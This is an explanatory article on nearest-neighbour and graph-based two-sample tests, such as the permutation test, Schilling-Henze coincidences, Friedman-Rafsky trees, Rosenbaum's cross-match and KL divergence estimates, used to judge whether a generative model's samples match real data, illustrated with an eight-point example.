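# Nearest-neighbour tests of whether a synthetic sample matches real data

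## The question: could two sets of points come from one distribution?

A two-sample test uses two sets of observations to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that both come from one distribution. Medical researchers use these tests to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and engineers use them to detect drift in incoming data. Developers also use them to evaluate generative models, or generators, which are programs that learn from real examples (photographs, three-dimensional shapes, rows of a table) and then produce new ones. The developers want to know whether the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones. One family of methods uses the distances between points and which points are nearest to each other. Statisticians developed the first tests of this kind between 1960 and 1990, and several of the scores that developers now report for generators use the same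 idea.

The data are n₁ real points and n₂ generated points, each a list of d numbers. For a colour image 32 pixels on a side, with three numbers per pixel, d = 3,072. The real points are drawn independently from a distribution P and the generated points from a distribution Q, and both densities are unknown. In *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, English, Lai and colleagues (2026) state the null hypothesis as P = Q and the alternative as P ≠ Q, with only the two finite datasets as evidence.

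Some generators supply Q, the distribution they sample from, but generative adversarial networks, an influential type of image generator, do not. They produce samples but no probability for any given image, as *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out. This rules out the conventional check, which measures how much probability the model assigns to real data it has never seen. We therefore have to compare the generated samples with real ones.

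### Level, power and the p-value

A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which is large when the samples look different. The p-value is the probability, if P = Q, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The tester rejects P = Q when the p-value is no larger than a threshold α chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

Rejecting the hypothesis that P = Q when it is true is a type I error, and failing to reject it when P and Q differ is a type II error. A test has level α if the probability of a type I error is at most α. English and colleagues require that bound to hold whatever the common distribution is, which matters because that distribution is unknown. Power is the probability of rejecting when P and Q differ.

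A test can have the right level and still be useless. A procedure that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty has level 0.05, but its power is also 0.05 against every difference. A test's power depends on the sample sizes and on how P and Q differ, so a test may be very good at detecting a shifted average and very poor at detecting a changed correlation. The *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) on two-sample testing separates power at a given sample size from consistency. A test is consistent if its power against any fixed difference tends to 1 as the samples grow. Consistency is a weak guarantee, because high power may require far larger samples than anyone has.

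### The permutation test

To turn a statistic into a p-value, one needs to know how the statistic behaves when P = Q, and that generally depends on the unknown P. The permutation test gets round this by using the data itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher in 1935, who assumed that one would go through every possible relabelling, and the use of a random subset to Meyer Dwass in 1957. The steps are:

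1. Put both samples together into one pooled sample of N = n₁ + n₂ points, each with its label, "real" or "generated".
2. Compute the statistic with the true labels.
3. Leave the points where they are and shuffle the labels among them at random, so that n₁ points again carry the label "real". Compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 999.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the true labelling) / (number of shuffles + 1).

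If 12 of the 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the true one, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013.

The test works because the labels are exchangeable when P = Q. In that case, a label records only which sample a point came from, so every way of distributing the labels over the pooled points is equally likely. The true statistic is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 values, and the chance that it lands in the top 50 is 5% (or less, if there are ties). This holds whatever the shape of P, the number of dimensions or the size of the samples. *PTED* (Stone, 2026), a paper on a software package for such tests, calls the test exact for this reason: its type I error rate never exceeds the nominal level. The paper also notes that the procedure works with any statistic computable from two samples. The choice of statistic therefore affects the test's power but not its validity.

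The 1 in the numerator counts the true labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth show that without it, a test with 20 shuffles and α = 0.05 rejects 2 times in 21 when the two distributions are equal, nearly twice as often as it should. With thousands of shuffles the error is tiny for one test, but it still matters across many tests. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if no gene differs between the groups. No correction for multiple testing can raise those p-values above zero. With the 1 in place, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of shuffles plus one, so 99 shuffles can never give less than 0.01.

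Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test keeps its level when the allowed shuffles form a group, meaning that undoing a shuffle or performing two in a row gives another allowed shuffle. Some researchers had used only "balanced" shuffles, which split each original sample evenly between the new ones. These shuffles do not form a group, and the resulting tests reject too often.

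### Why not simply count points in cells?

The obvious statistic comes from a histogram. Divide the space into cells, count how many points from each sample fall in each cell, and compare the counts. This works well in two dimensions. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, found that a chi-square test on a coarse five-by-five grid often beat every other method in the study when the two distributions matched on each coordinate separately and differed only in how the coordinates were related.

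He also restricted the method to two dimensions. It breaks down in high dimensions because the number of cells grows exponentially. Ten bins per axis make 10 cells on a line, 100 in the plane and 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. A million points from each sample could occupy at most two million of those 10²⁰ cells, or one in 50 trillion. Unless the data cluster very tightly, nearly every occupied cell holds a single point, and two samples from the same distribution share cells about as rarely as two samples from different ones. Coarser bins do not solve this, since even two bins per axis on those 32-pixel images give 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits.

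Distribution functions, the other classical tool, also become hard to use in high dimensions. In one dimension, the distribution function of a sample at x is the share of its points at or below x, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the functions of the two samples. That gap always occurs at a data point, so it is quick to find. In d dimensions, the function at x is the share of points at or below x in every coordinate. Rolke explains that when a sample is compared with a known distribution, the largest gap can then occur at any combination of the observed coordinates, and n points give nᵈ combinations. For 100 points in 20 dimensions, that is 10⁴⁰. The function also carries very little information in high dimensions. If the 20 coordinates are independent, only about a millionth of the distribution lies below the point at the median of every coordinate, so a sample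 of a few thousand will usually show a share of zero there.

*Refereeing the Referees* (2024), a comparison of tests for validating generators, applies one-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics to multidimensional data by averaging them over the coordinates or by computing them after projecting the data onto many lines. A generator that gets the distribution of each pixel right but the relations between pixels wrong would pass the test that averages over coordinates.

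*High-Dimensional, Two-Sample Testing*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, states that for smooth densities at a fixed sample size, the smallest difference any test can reliably detect grows with the dimension. Some of the difficulty therefore remains whichever statistic is used.

### What a nearest neighbour reveals

The distance between two points is a single number in any dimension, and every point has a nearest neighbour however sparse the data. If the real and generated samples are well mixed, a point's nearest neighbour in the pooled sample is real or generated roughly in proportion to the sample sizes. Images of a kind that only the generator produces tend to have one another as neighbours, as do real images of a kind it never produces. *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016) credits Schilling (1986) and Henze (1988) with the test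 based on this pattern, which rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions when too few links between neighbours run from one sample to the other.

If the two distributions are equal, the expected share of neighbours with the same label depends on the sample sizes. With 1,000 points in each sample, a real point has 999 other real points and 1,000 generated ones around it, so its nearest neighbour is real with probability 999/1,999, just under a half. With 1,000 real and 9,000 generated points, a real point has a real neighbour about 10% of the time and a generated point has a generated neighbour about 90% of the time, so about 82% of all points have a neighbour with the same label. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the general value as π² + (1 − π)², where π is the fraction of the pooled sample that comes from the first group. The permutation test accounts for this automatically,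 because each shuffle keeps the sample sizes. It also takes little computation, because shuffling labels does not move any point and the neighbours need to be found only once.

These tests assume that points close together are similar. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a doubtful measure of similarity between images, so developers usually measure distance between embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a trained network assigns to images. Distances also tend to become nearly equal as the dimension grows, which can make the nearest neighbour meaningless.

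### Training, held-out and generated samples

A generated sample can be compared with either the training sample, which the generator was trained on, or a held-out sample, which comes from the same source but was not used in training. The choice decides which question a test answers. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) uses both real samples together with the generated one.

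Comparing generated points with held-out points tests whether P = Q. The two sets are independent, so if P = Q their labels are exchangeable and the permutation test keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level. Generated points are not independent of the training points, and may fit them better than fresh real data would. Many scores improve with this closer fit. *On Training Sample Memorization* notes that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of embeddings, gives a very good value to a model that has only memorised a small sample. Meehan and colleagues write that a generator that reproduces its training set will pass most of the usual tests.

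Testing against held-out data does not expose a generator that copies its training data either. If the generator returns a random selection of its training points, each at most once, those points are independent draws from P. A test that compares them with held-out points will therefore reject no more often than its level allows, even though the generator has produced no new points.

Detecting copying requires all three samples, training, held-out and generated. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) describes a generator as overfitting when it is more likely to produce samples close to the training set than to the held-out set. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turn this kind of comparison into a permutation test by shuffling the "training" and "held-out" labels among the real points and leaving the generated points fixed. Randomly splitting one pool of real data guarantees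 that, if the generator memorised nothing, these labels are exchangeable given its output.

One of their simulations separates the two questions. The data follow a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, and the generator produces normal points with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, so its distribution is wrong. Shuffling the training and held-out labels still gives p = 0.91, as it should, because the generator never sees the training points and cannot memorise them.

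### Tests and scores

People use the same statistics either as a test, with a p-value, or as a score for ranking generators. Because no generator is perfect, the test result depends heavily on how much data the tester collects. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, trained a generator on 500,000 points from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters in four dimensions and tested it against the true distribution. With 5,000 generated points, the median result corresponded to a p-value of about 0.35, an easy pass. For the same generator, the p-value was about 0.03 with 10,000 points and about 0.0001 with 20,000.

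*Informative Features for Model Comparison* (2018) cites an experiment in which a test rejected every adversarial network in a set, and calls the conclusion that all models are wrong trivial. The paper considers it more useful to ask which of two generators is closer to the data. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) had already built a test for this in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*. Their test takes a reference sample and the output of two generators and determines whether one output is significantly closer to the reference, so the ranking comes with an error rate.

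Most published rankings report the statistic without a significance test. Stone accepts this where no current generator could pass a test, and suggests ordering models by their p-values or by the statistic itself. The statistic seems the better choice, because with 512 shuffles no p-value can fall below 1/513, and all the bad generators would tie at that value. Testing and ranking tend to agree in practice. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) compared 1,000 images from each of several recent generators with 1,000 real ones, and test power generally rose as a variant of FID got worse. But a score alone has no significance level, and a small gap between two generators may be sampling noise.

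Passing the test is weak evidence of equality, because the test may lack power. Stone compared 100 points from a normal distribution with a second normal sample containing one outlier, and none of the tests he tried rejected equality, however far out he put the outlier. An exact test has to allow for both distributions having a rare, distant region that only one sample happened to hit. If the distributions are equal and the samples are the same size, a single point from such a region lands in the generated sample half the time.

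Getting positive evidence of similarity requires reversing the usual hypotheses. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) take as the null hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least some margin, which the user must choose. Rejecting it supports the claim that the distributions are close. The version of the test that relies on a normal approximation can exceed its error rate when the margin or the sample is small. The version based on resampling controls the error rate better but has less power.

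## How the statistics are computed

An example with eight numbers shows how each statistic works. Let the real points be 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and the generated points 3.2, 5, 6.1 and 8. From left to right, with R for real and G for generated, the order is R R R G R G G G. The generated points lie further to the right on average, with a mean of 5.6 compared with 2.0 for the real points. The example uses one dimension to keep the arithmetic short, but the same steps work in any dimension because the statistics need only the distances between points and, in two cases, the number of dimensions d.

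There are 70 ways to label four of the eight points "real", few enough to compute the statistic for all of them. The p-value is the share of these labellings whose statistic is at least as extreme as that of the true labelling. Tests that shuffle the labels at random add 1 to the counts to include the true labelling, but that isn't needed here because the 70 already include it.

### Weiss's spheres

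Weiss (1960, *Two-Sample Tests for Multivariate Distributions*) drew a sphere around every point of one sample, with a radius of half the distance to the nearest other point of that sample. Spheres of that size cannot overlap, which simplified his analysis. He then counted the points of the other sample inside each sphere. Rosenbaum (2005, *An exact distribution-free test comparing two multivariate distributions based on adjacency*) reports that Weiss suggested using the number of empty spheres as the test statistic. More spheres are empty when the samples lie further apart.

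In the example, the real point nearest to 2.5 is 1, at a distance of 1.5. The sphere around 2.5 has half that distance as its radius, 0.75, and contains the generated point 3.2. The sphere around 4.5 has radius 1 and contains 5. The spheres around 0 and 1 are empty, so the statistic is 2 out of 4. Of the 70 labellings, 62 give at least two empty spheres, so p = 0.89.

The generated points 6.1 and 8 lie outside every sphere, so they are not counted, although they are the strongest sign of a shift. Halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so more generated points fall outside the spheres as the dimension grows. By Weiss's limiting formula, if the distributions are equal and the samples are large and of the same size, the share of empty spheres tends to 2ᵈ/(2ᵈ + 1), which is two thirds on a line, 0.8 in the plane and 0.999 in ten dimensions.

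### Friedman and Steppel's neighbour counts

Weiss fixed a region around each point and counted the points inside it. *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors* (Schilling, 1986) describes a 1974 technical memo in which Friedman and Steppel fixed the number of neighbours instead. For each point of the pooled sample, they found the k closest other points and counted how many belonged to the first sample. Because k is fixed, even an isolated point has a count.

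With k = 2, the real points 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5 have 2, 2, 1 and 0 real points among their two nearest neighbours. The generated points 3.2, 5, 6.1 and 8 have 2, 1, 1 and 0. The averages are 1.25 for the real points and 1.00 for the generated ones. If the distributions were equal, we would expect averages of 0.86 and 1.14. The expected average is lower for real points because a point is not its own neighbour, so three of the other seven points are real for a real point and four are for a generated point. Real points have more real neighbours than expected by chance, and generated points have slightly fewer.

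Friedman and Steppel proposed two ways to turn the counts into a test. One uses a t statistic to compare the average counts of the two samples. The other compares the full set of counts with a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials. But the counts are not independent, because neighbouring points share neighbours, so the standard tables give the wrong p-value. Friedman and Steppel therefore used a permutation test.

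### Friedman and Rafsky's spanning tree

For one-dimensional data, the Wald-Wolfowitz test needs no choice of k. It sorts the pooled sample and counts the runs, which are unbroken stretches of one label. The example has four runs: R R R, G, R and G G G. Few runs mean that the two samples overlap little. Points in higher dimensions have no sorted order, so *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests* (Friedman and Rafsky, 1979) replaces the sorted list with a tree.

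A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length, and Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, note that there is only one if all the distances between points differ. Kruskal's algorithm, which Rosenbaum used in his comparison, builds it in three steps:

1. Sort all pairs of points by distance, shortest first.
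2. Go down the list and add each link, unless the points at its two ends are already connected through earlier links.
3. Stop when the tree has N − 1 links, where N is the size of the pooled sample.

In the example, the algorithm adds links of length 0.5 (from 4.5 to 5), 0.7 (2.5 to 3.2), 1 (0 to 1), 1.1 (5 to 6.1), 1.3 (3.2 to 4.5) and 1.5 (1 to 2.5). It then skips two pairs, 4.5 and 6.1 (distance 1.6) and 3.2 and 5 (distance 1.8), because each pair is already connected through a point between them. The last link has length 1.9, from 6.1 to 8. When the points lie on a line, the tree always joins each point to the next one.

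The statistic is the number of links that join a real point to a generated one. Here there are three: 2.5 to 3.2, 3.2 to 4.5, and 4.5 to 5. Cutting these cross links leaves the four runs, and there is always one more run than there are cross links. If the two distributions are equal, the expected number of cross links is 2n₁n₂/N, which is 4 here. Of the 70 possible labellings, 26 have three or fewer cross links, so p = 26/70 = 0.37.

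Chen and Friedman (2013), in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, call any test of this kind an edge-count test, because links in a graph are called edges. The same count works on other graphs. Friedman and Rafsky also tried denser graphs, made by combining the minimum spanning tree with the shortest tree that uses none of its links, and so on.

They also proposed a test on the tree's ends, the points with a single link. These tend to lie on the outskirts of the data, so if most of them come from one sample, that sample probably spreads more widely. In the example the ends are 0 and 8, one from each sample, so the test gives no evidence of a difference in spread.

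### The coincidence statistic of Schilling and Henze

The coincidence statistic T uses the k-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins every point of the pooled sample to its k closest points. It is the share of those links whose two ends have the same label:

T = (number of links with matching labels) / (Nk)

Large values of the statistic are evidence that the distributions differ. Schilling found the nearest neighbours using straight-line distance. *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test Based on the Number of Nearest Neighbor Type Coincidences* (Henze, 1988) allowed any distance that comes from a norm (a rule for the length of a vector) and extended the test to more than two samples.

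With k = 1, the neighbours in the example are these:

| Point | Label | Nearest neighbour | Its label | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1 | R | yes |
| 1 | R | 0 | R | yes |
| 2.5 | R | 3.2 | G | no |
| 3.2 | G | 2.5 | R | no |
| 4.5 | R | 5 | G | no |
| 5 | G | 4.5 | R | no |
| 6.1 | G | 5 | G | yes |
| 8 | G | 6.1 | G | yes |

Four of the eight points have the same label as their nearest neighbour, so T = 0.5. If the distributions are equal, the exact expected value of T is [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)], which here is 24/56, or 3.43 matches out of 8. Of the 70 possible labellings, 38 give four or more matches, so p = 38/70 ≈ 0.54.

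Links have a direction. The nearest neighbour of 8 is 6.1, but the nearest neighbour of 6.1 is 5. When two points are each other's nearest neighbour, as 0 and 1 are, the pair counts twice, so changing one label can change the total by two or more. This dependence between links makes the variance of T hard to calculate when the distributions are equal.

The p-value depends on k. With k = 2, the same data give 16 links, 9 of which match, and 18 labellings give at least 9 matches, so the p-value falls from 0.54 to 0.26. A tester who tries several values of k and reports the smallest p-value will reject the null hypothesis too often, so k has to be fixed in advance, or the permutation test has to include the search over k.

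T is closely related to the earlier counts. If the two samples are the same size, the difference between Friedman and Steppel's two averages increases with T, so ranking the 70 labellings by either gives the same order. The spanning tree contains every link from a point to its nearest neighbour, so it overlaps with the nearest-neighbour graph. The p-values differ because the tree also needs links that join separate clusters.

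Schilling also tried T on real data, the iris measurements that statisticians have used as a test case since 1936. He took 50 flowers from each of two similar species and used only sepal length and width, on which the species are most alike. The value of T expected by chance is 0.495. He found 0.600 with three neighbours and 0.615 with ten, which are 2.7 and 5.5 standard deviations above chance. MATLAB has included the test as the function *knntest* since release R2025a.

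T gives the closest neighbour and the k-th closest equal weight. Schilling checked whether weighting the links by rank would help, and calculated that even the best weights would reduce the number of observations needed in large samples by only about 2% to 3%. He considered this gain too small to pursue.

### Rosenbaum's cross-match

In a neighbour graph, one point can be the neighbour of many others. Rosenbaum's cross-match test avoids this by dividing the pooled sample into pairs, with each point in exactly one pair, so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. The statistic is the number of pairs that contain one point from each sample, and a small number is evidence that the distributions differ. If the pooled sample has an odd number of points, the method adds an artificial point at distance zero from every other point, pairs the points as before, and discards the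 pair that contains the artificial point.

On a line, the best pairing joins the first point to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. The pairs here are (0, 1), (2.5, 3.2), (4.5, 5) and (6.1, 8). The middle two pairs are mixed, so the statistic is 2.

The advantage is that no shuffling is needed. Once the pairs are fixed, the number of labellings with exactly a mixed pairs depends only on the sample sizes. With I pairs, of which a are mixed, b contain two real points and c contain two generated points, that number is

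2ᵃ · I! / (a! b! c!)

The factorials count the ways to choose which pairs are of which kind, and each mixed pair can be labelled in two ways. For four pairs, the formula gives 6 labellings with no mixed pairs, 48 with two and 16 with four, for a total of 70. The number of mixed pairs can't be odd, because that would leave an odd number of the four real points to pair with each other. The probability of two or fewer mixed pairs is 54/70, so p = 0.77.

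These probabilities do not depend on the distribution of the data or the number of dimensions. For the tree, however, the variance of the number of cross links depends on the data, because it changes with how many links meet at each point.

Rosenbaum applied the test to brain scans of nine patients with malformed blood vessels in the left hemisphere and nine healthy people. Each scan gave two numbers, one for each language task, measuring how far activity leaned to the left or right side. The pairing produced one mixed pair, the fewest possible with nine people in each group, which gives a p-value of 0.026. Friedman and Rafsky's test on the same distances gave 7 separate pieces, 1.5 standard deviations below the expected 10, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.07.

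The cross-match count gives a pair of near-identical points the same weight as a pair of distant ones. Rosenbaum also proposed a version that ranks the pairs from the longest distance to the shortest and adds up the ranks of the mixed pairs. A mixed pair that lies far apart is weak evidence that the samples overlap, so it adds little to the sum. In the brain data, the one mixed pair was also the longest of the nine, and p dropped to 0.003. In the eight-point example, the two mixed pairs are the two shortest, so the sum is 7, the largest possible with two mixed pairs, and p stays at 0.77.

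### What the counts leave out

Apart from Rosenbaum's ranks, the graph statistics use distances only to decide which points to link. If the generated point 8 moves to 800, its nearest neighbour is still 6.1, and the tree and the pairing still join it to 6.1. All three statistics and their p-values stay the same, although anyone looking at the data would see that something is wrong with the generator.

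Because the statistics only count links between neighbours, a single extreme measurement cannot dominate the result. The same methods also work for any objects with a defined distance between them, such as networks or sequences. But a count of links cannot measure how far apart two samples are once their points no longer mix. If every point has the same label as its neighbours, T equals 1 whether the gap is small or large.

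Energy-distance and kernel tests keep more of the information by averaging over all pairs of points. Other methods still use nearest neighbours and measure how far each point is from them.

### Bickel and Breiman's goodness-of-fit test

A goodness-of-fit test compares one sample with a known density. If a generator supplies a density, its developers can test whether held-out real data fit it. Bickel and Breiman (1983), in *Sums of Functions of Nearest Neighbor Distances, Moment Bounds, Limit Theorems*, based their test on the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour.

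The idea is that points crowd together where the density is high. If the hypothesised density f₀ is right, the ball that reaches from a point to its nearest neighbour should contain about 1/n of the total probability, with random variation. Let q be the probability inside the ball. The chance that none of the other n − 1 points falls in a region of probability q is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is close to exp(−nq) for large n. It follows that the quantity

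U = exp(−n · f₀(x) · V(R))

is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Here R is the distance from the point x to its nearest neighbour, V(R) is the volume of a ball of that radius, and f₀(x) · V(R) approximates q. A U near 0 means that the nearest neighbour is further away than f₀ predicts, and a U near 1 means that it is closer.

The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the i-th smallest of the n values of U and i/n. Suppose a generator's density is flat, 0.1 everywhere between 0 and 10. The real points 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5 have nearest-neighbour distances of 1, 1, 1.5 and 2, and on a line V(R) = 2R. The values of U are therefore 0.45, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the sum of squares is 0.44. One can estimate the p-value by drawing many samples of four points from the flat density and finding the fraction whose sum exceeds 0.44.

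The points 0 and 1 have the same U because they are each other's nearest neighbours. The values are therefore not independent, and the even spread is only approximate. This made the test reject too often when Williams (2010) tried it on simulated particle-physics data in *How good are your fits?*. With a cut-off that should reject a correct density 5% of the time, it rejected between 12% and 21% of the time, depending on the sample size. He found the test quick but not very powerful, and recommended plotting the U values as a diagnostic instead of using a p-value. The software library Pyro offers the same transformation for checking samples against a density, followed by a chi-square test on the binned values.

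Later statisticians generalised the idea. In 1983 Schilling added weights that make the test more sensitive to a difference the tester specifies in advance, according to the annotated bibliography *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (2011). *Multivariate goodness-of-fit on flat and curved spaces via nearest neighbor distances*, by Ebner, Henze and Yukich, uses powers of the volume of the ball around each point that reaches its k-th neighbour, and its tests also apply to data on curved surfaces.

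### The nearest-neighbour estimate of divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the generated distribution Q and the real distribution P, with densities q and p, it is the average of log(q/p) over points drawn from Q. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú showed how to estimate it from two samples in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*.

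Take n generated points and m real ones. For each generated point, let ρ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other generated points, and ν the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the real points. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, explain the formula in three steps:

1. A ball of radius ρ around the point contains k of the other n − 1 generated points, so it holds about k/(n − 1) of the generated distribution. Dividing by the ball's volume gives an estimate of q at that point.
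2. A ball of radius ν contains k of the m real points. Dividing k/m by its volume gives an estimate of p.
3. In the ratio q/p, k cancels, and so does everything in the volumes except the radii to the power d. What remains is (ν/ρ)ᵈ · m/(n − 1).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the generated points gives

D = (d/n) Σ log(ν/ρ) + log(m/(n − 1))

The worked example has d = 1, k = 1 and n = m = 4:

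| Generated point | ρ (to the nearest generated point) | ν (to the nearest real point) | log(ν/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.79 |
| 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.61 |

The logarithms average −0.19, and adding log(4/3) = 0.29 gives an estimate of about 0.10. The points 3.2 and 5 lower the estimate because they lie closer to real points than to other generated ones, while 6.1 and 8 raise it. A generated sample made up of the four rightmost points would score 1.32. Of the 70 labellings, 37 give an estimate of at least 0.10, so the permutation test has p = 0.53.

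The divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two samples, so that the average is over the real points, gives 0.24. This direction heavily penalises a generator for missing a region that real data occupy, while the other penalises it for producing points where there are no real data. The estimate can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. For example, it would be −0.58 if the labels alternated along the line, starting with a real point.

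A statistic that uses the lengths of links can still be insensitive to some large distances. When the generated point moves from 8 to 800, its ρ becomes 793.9 and its ν becomes 795.5. Their ratio is almost 1, so its logarithm is almost 0, and the estimate falls from 0.10 to −0.05. The ratio gives hardly any information about an isolated point because such a point is far from both samples.

Exact copies can make the estimate infinite when k = 1. If a generated point coincides with a real one, ν = 0 and the estimate is minus infinity. If two generated points are identical, ρ = 0 and the estimate is plus infinity. Image collections often contain duplicates, so a user has to remove them or choose a larger k.

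Each density estimate in the formula uses only k points, so with k fixed it stays noisy however large the samples are. Pérez-Cruz, in *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables*, proved that the divergence estimate still converges to the true value, because it averages many of these noisy estimates. *A New Estimator of Kullback--Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) gives a common variant that replaces the logarithm of m/(n − 1) with ψ(m) − ψ(n − 1), where ψ is the digamma function. The digamma function is close to the logarithm for large numbers, so the change matters mainly in small samples. With four points in each sample, it moves the estimate from 0.10 to 0.15. *Statistical estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) allows a different number of neighbours in each sample, which is useful when one sample is much larger.

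Zhao and Lai worked out how quickly the bias shrinks as the samples grow. If the data have a sharp boundary, balls near the edge extend into empty space, and the method underestimates the density there. If the density fades out smoothly, the bias comes from the tails, where points are so sparse that the balls become very large. For data with tails like those of a normal distribution, their bound on the bias falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. They also proved that no other method can do much better under the same assumptions. Such an estimate for an image generator is therefore likely to have a large bias, and comparisons between generators are more reliable than the value itself, provided the sample sizes are equal.

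### Cost

The simplest way to find nearest neighbours is to calculate the distance between every pair of points. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated points there are about 200 million pairs, which a modern graphics processor can handle quickly. Schilling cites a faster search, published in 1975, that finds the k nearest neighbours of all N points in time proportional to kN log N. Its running time also grows considerably with the dimension, so comparing all pairs is often no slower for data with hundreds of coordinates.

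| Statistic | Main computation | Steps for N pooled points | Work for each shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty spheres | Nearest neighbour within one sample, then a count in each sphere | about N² | New spheres and new counts |
| Neighbour counts and coincidence statistic | k nearest neighbours of every point | N², or kN log N in low dimension | Recount of kN links |
| Spanning tree | Sort the distances and add links | N² log N | Recount of N − 1 links |
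| Cross-match | Pairing with the smallest total distance | N³ | None |
| Divergence estimate | k-th neighbour in each of the two samples | about N² | New ρ and ν for every point |

The graph tests use the same graph for every shuffle of the labels, but the spheres and the divergence estimate need new radii each time, because the radii depend on which points share a label.

The cross-match test needs no shuffles, but pairing the points takes on the order of N³ steps. For 20,000 points, N³ is 8 trillion, or 40,000 times the number of pairs. Rosenbaum notes that multiplying two N × N matrices in the conventional way takes the same order of work, which was manageable for the 18 people in his brain study. At the sample sizes that developers of generators use, building the neighbour graph takes far less computation.

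### Why eight points are not enough

With these eight points, none of the tests comes close to rejecting the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. The p-values run from 0.26 for the coincidence statistic with k = 2 to 0.89 for the sphere statistic, even though the sample averages differ by 3.6 on a range of 8.

With eight points, four from each sample, there are only 70 possible labellings, which limits how small the p-values can be. The coincidence test with k = 1 gives its smallest p-value, 2/70 = 0.029, when all eight neighbours match. This happens for only two labellings, in which the four leftmost points carry one label and the four rightmost the other. Seven matches give the next smallest p-value, 6/70 = 0.086, so at the 0.05 level the test can reject only if the samples are perfectly separated. The cross-match and spheres tests cannot reject at all, because the cross-match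 has p = 6/70 even with no mixed pairs and the smallest p-value for the spheres is 8/70.

If 3.2 had been real and 4.5 generated, the samples would have been perfectly separated, and the coincidence test would have given a p-value of 0.029 instead of 0.54. These two points lie where the samples meet, and with so few points, half of all the links are in that region. A larger sample with the same shift would have many more links outside the overlap.

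The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as the samples grow. With ten points in each there are 184,756 labellings, and the coincidence test can give p-values far below any usual threshold. But a test that looks for any difference has less power against a specific kind of difference than a test designed to detect it. A permutation test on the difference between the two averages gives p = 4/70 = 0.057 for the same eight points. It does not reject either, but it comes much closer, because it uses the positions of all the points and looks for only one kind of difference. It would have no power against two distributions with the same average and different shapes. Rosenbaum therefore advises against using a general test like his to detect a shift or a change of spread that one already expects.

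## Calibration and its assumptions

Judging a value of T requires knowing its distribution when P = Q. A normal approximation gives this distribution for large samples, a permutation test gives it for samples of any size, and the cross-match test has an exact formula for it. All three methods assume that the labels are exchangeable, but common ways of collecting data and choosing outputs violate this assumption.

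### Schilling's theorem

Schilling proved that T is approximately normal in large samples when P = Q. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the shares of the pooled sample that are real and generated. If k stays fixed and the shares settle down as N grows, then

√(Nk) · (T − λ₁² − λ₂²) / σ

approaches a standard normal distribution. Here λ₁² + λ₂² is the chance value of T. After some rearrangement, Schilling's variance is

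σ² = λ₁λ₂ + 4λ₁²λ₂² · M − λ₁λ₂(λ₁ − λ₂)² · (1 − S)

M is the share of links that are mutual, meaning each point is among the other's k nearest neighbours. S measures how often points share a neighbour. It is 1/k times the variance, across the pooled sample, of the number of points that have a given point among their k nearest.

Mutual links raise the variance because they either both match or both fail. Shared neighbours affect the variance only if the sample sizes differ. Suppose one point in four is real. A link to a generated point then matches with probability 3/4 and a link to a real point with probability 1/4, so two links to the same point tend to match or fail together. With equal samples both probabilities are 1/2, and the last term of the formula is zero.

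M and S approach limits that depend only on k and d, not on the density of the data. Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, explains that the links at a point depend only on a small region around it. As the sample grows, that region shrinks until the density is almost constant across it. Two regions of constant density differ only in scale, and rescaling does not change the order of a point's neighbours. Henze proved that, for any distance that comes from a norm, the limits do not depend on the density.

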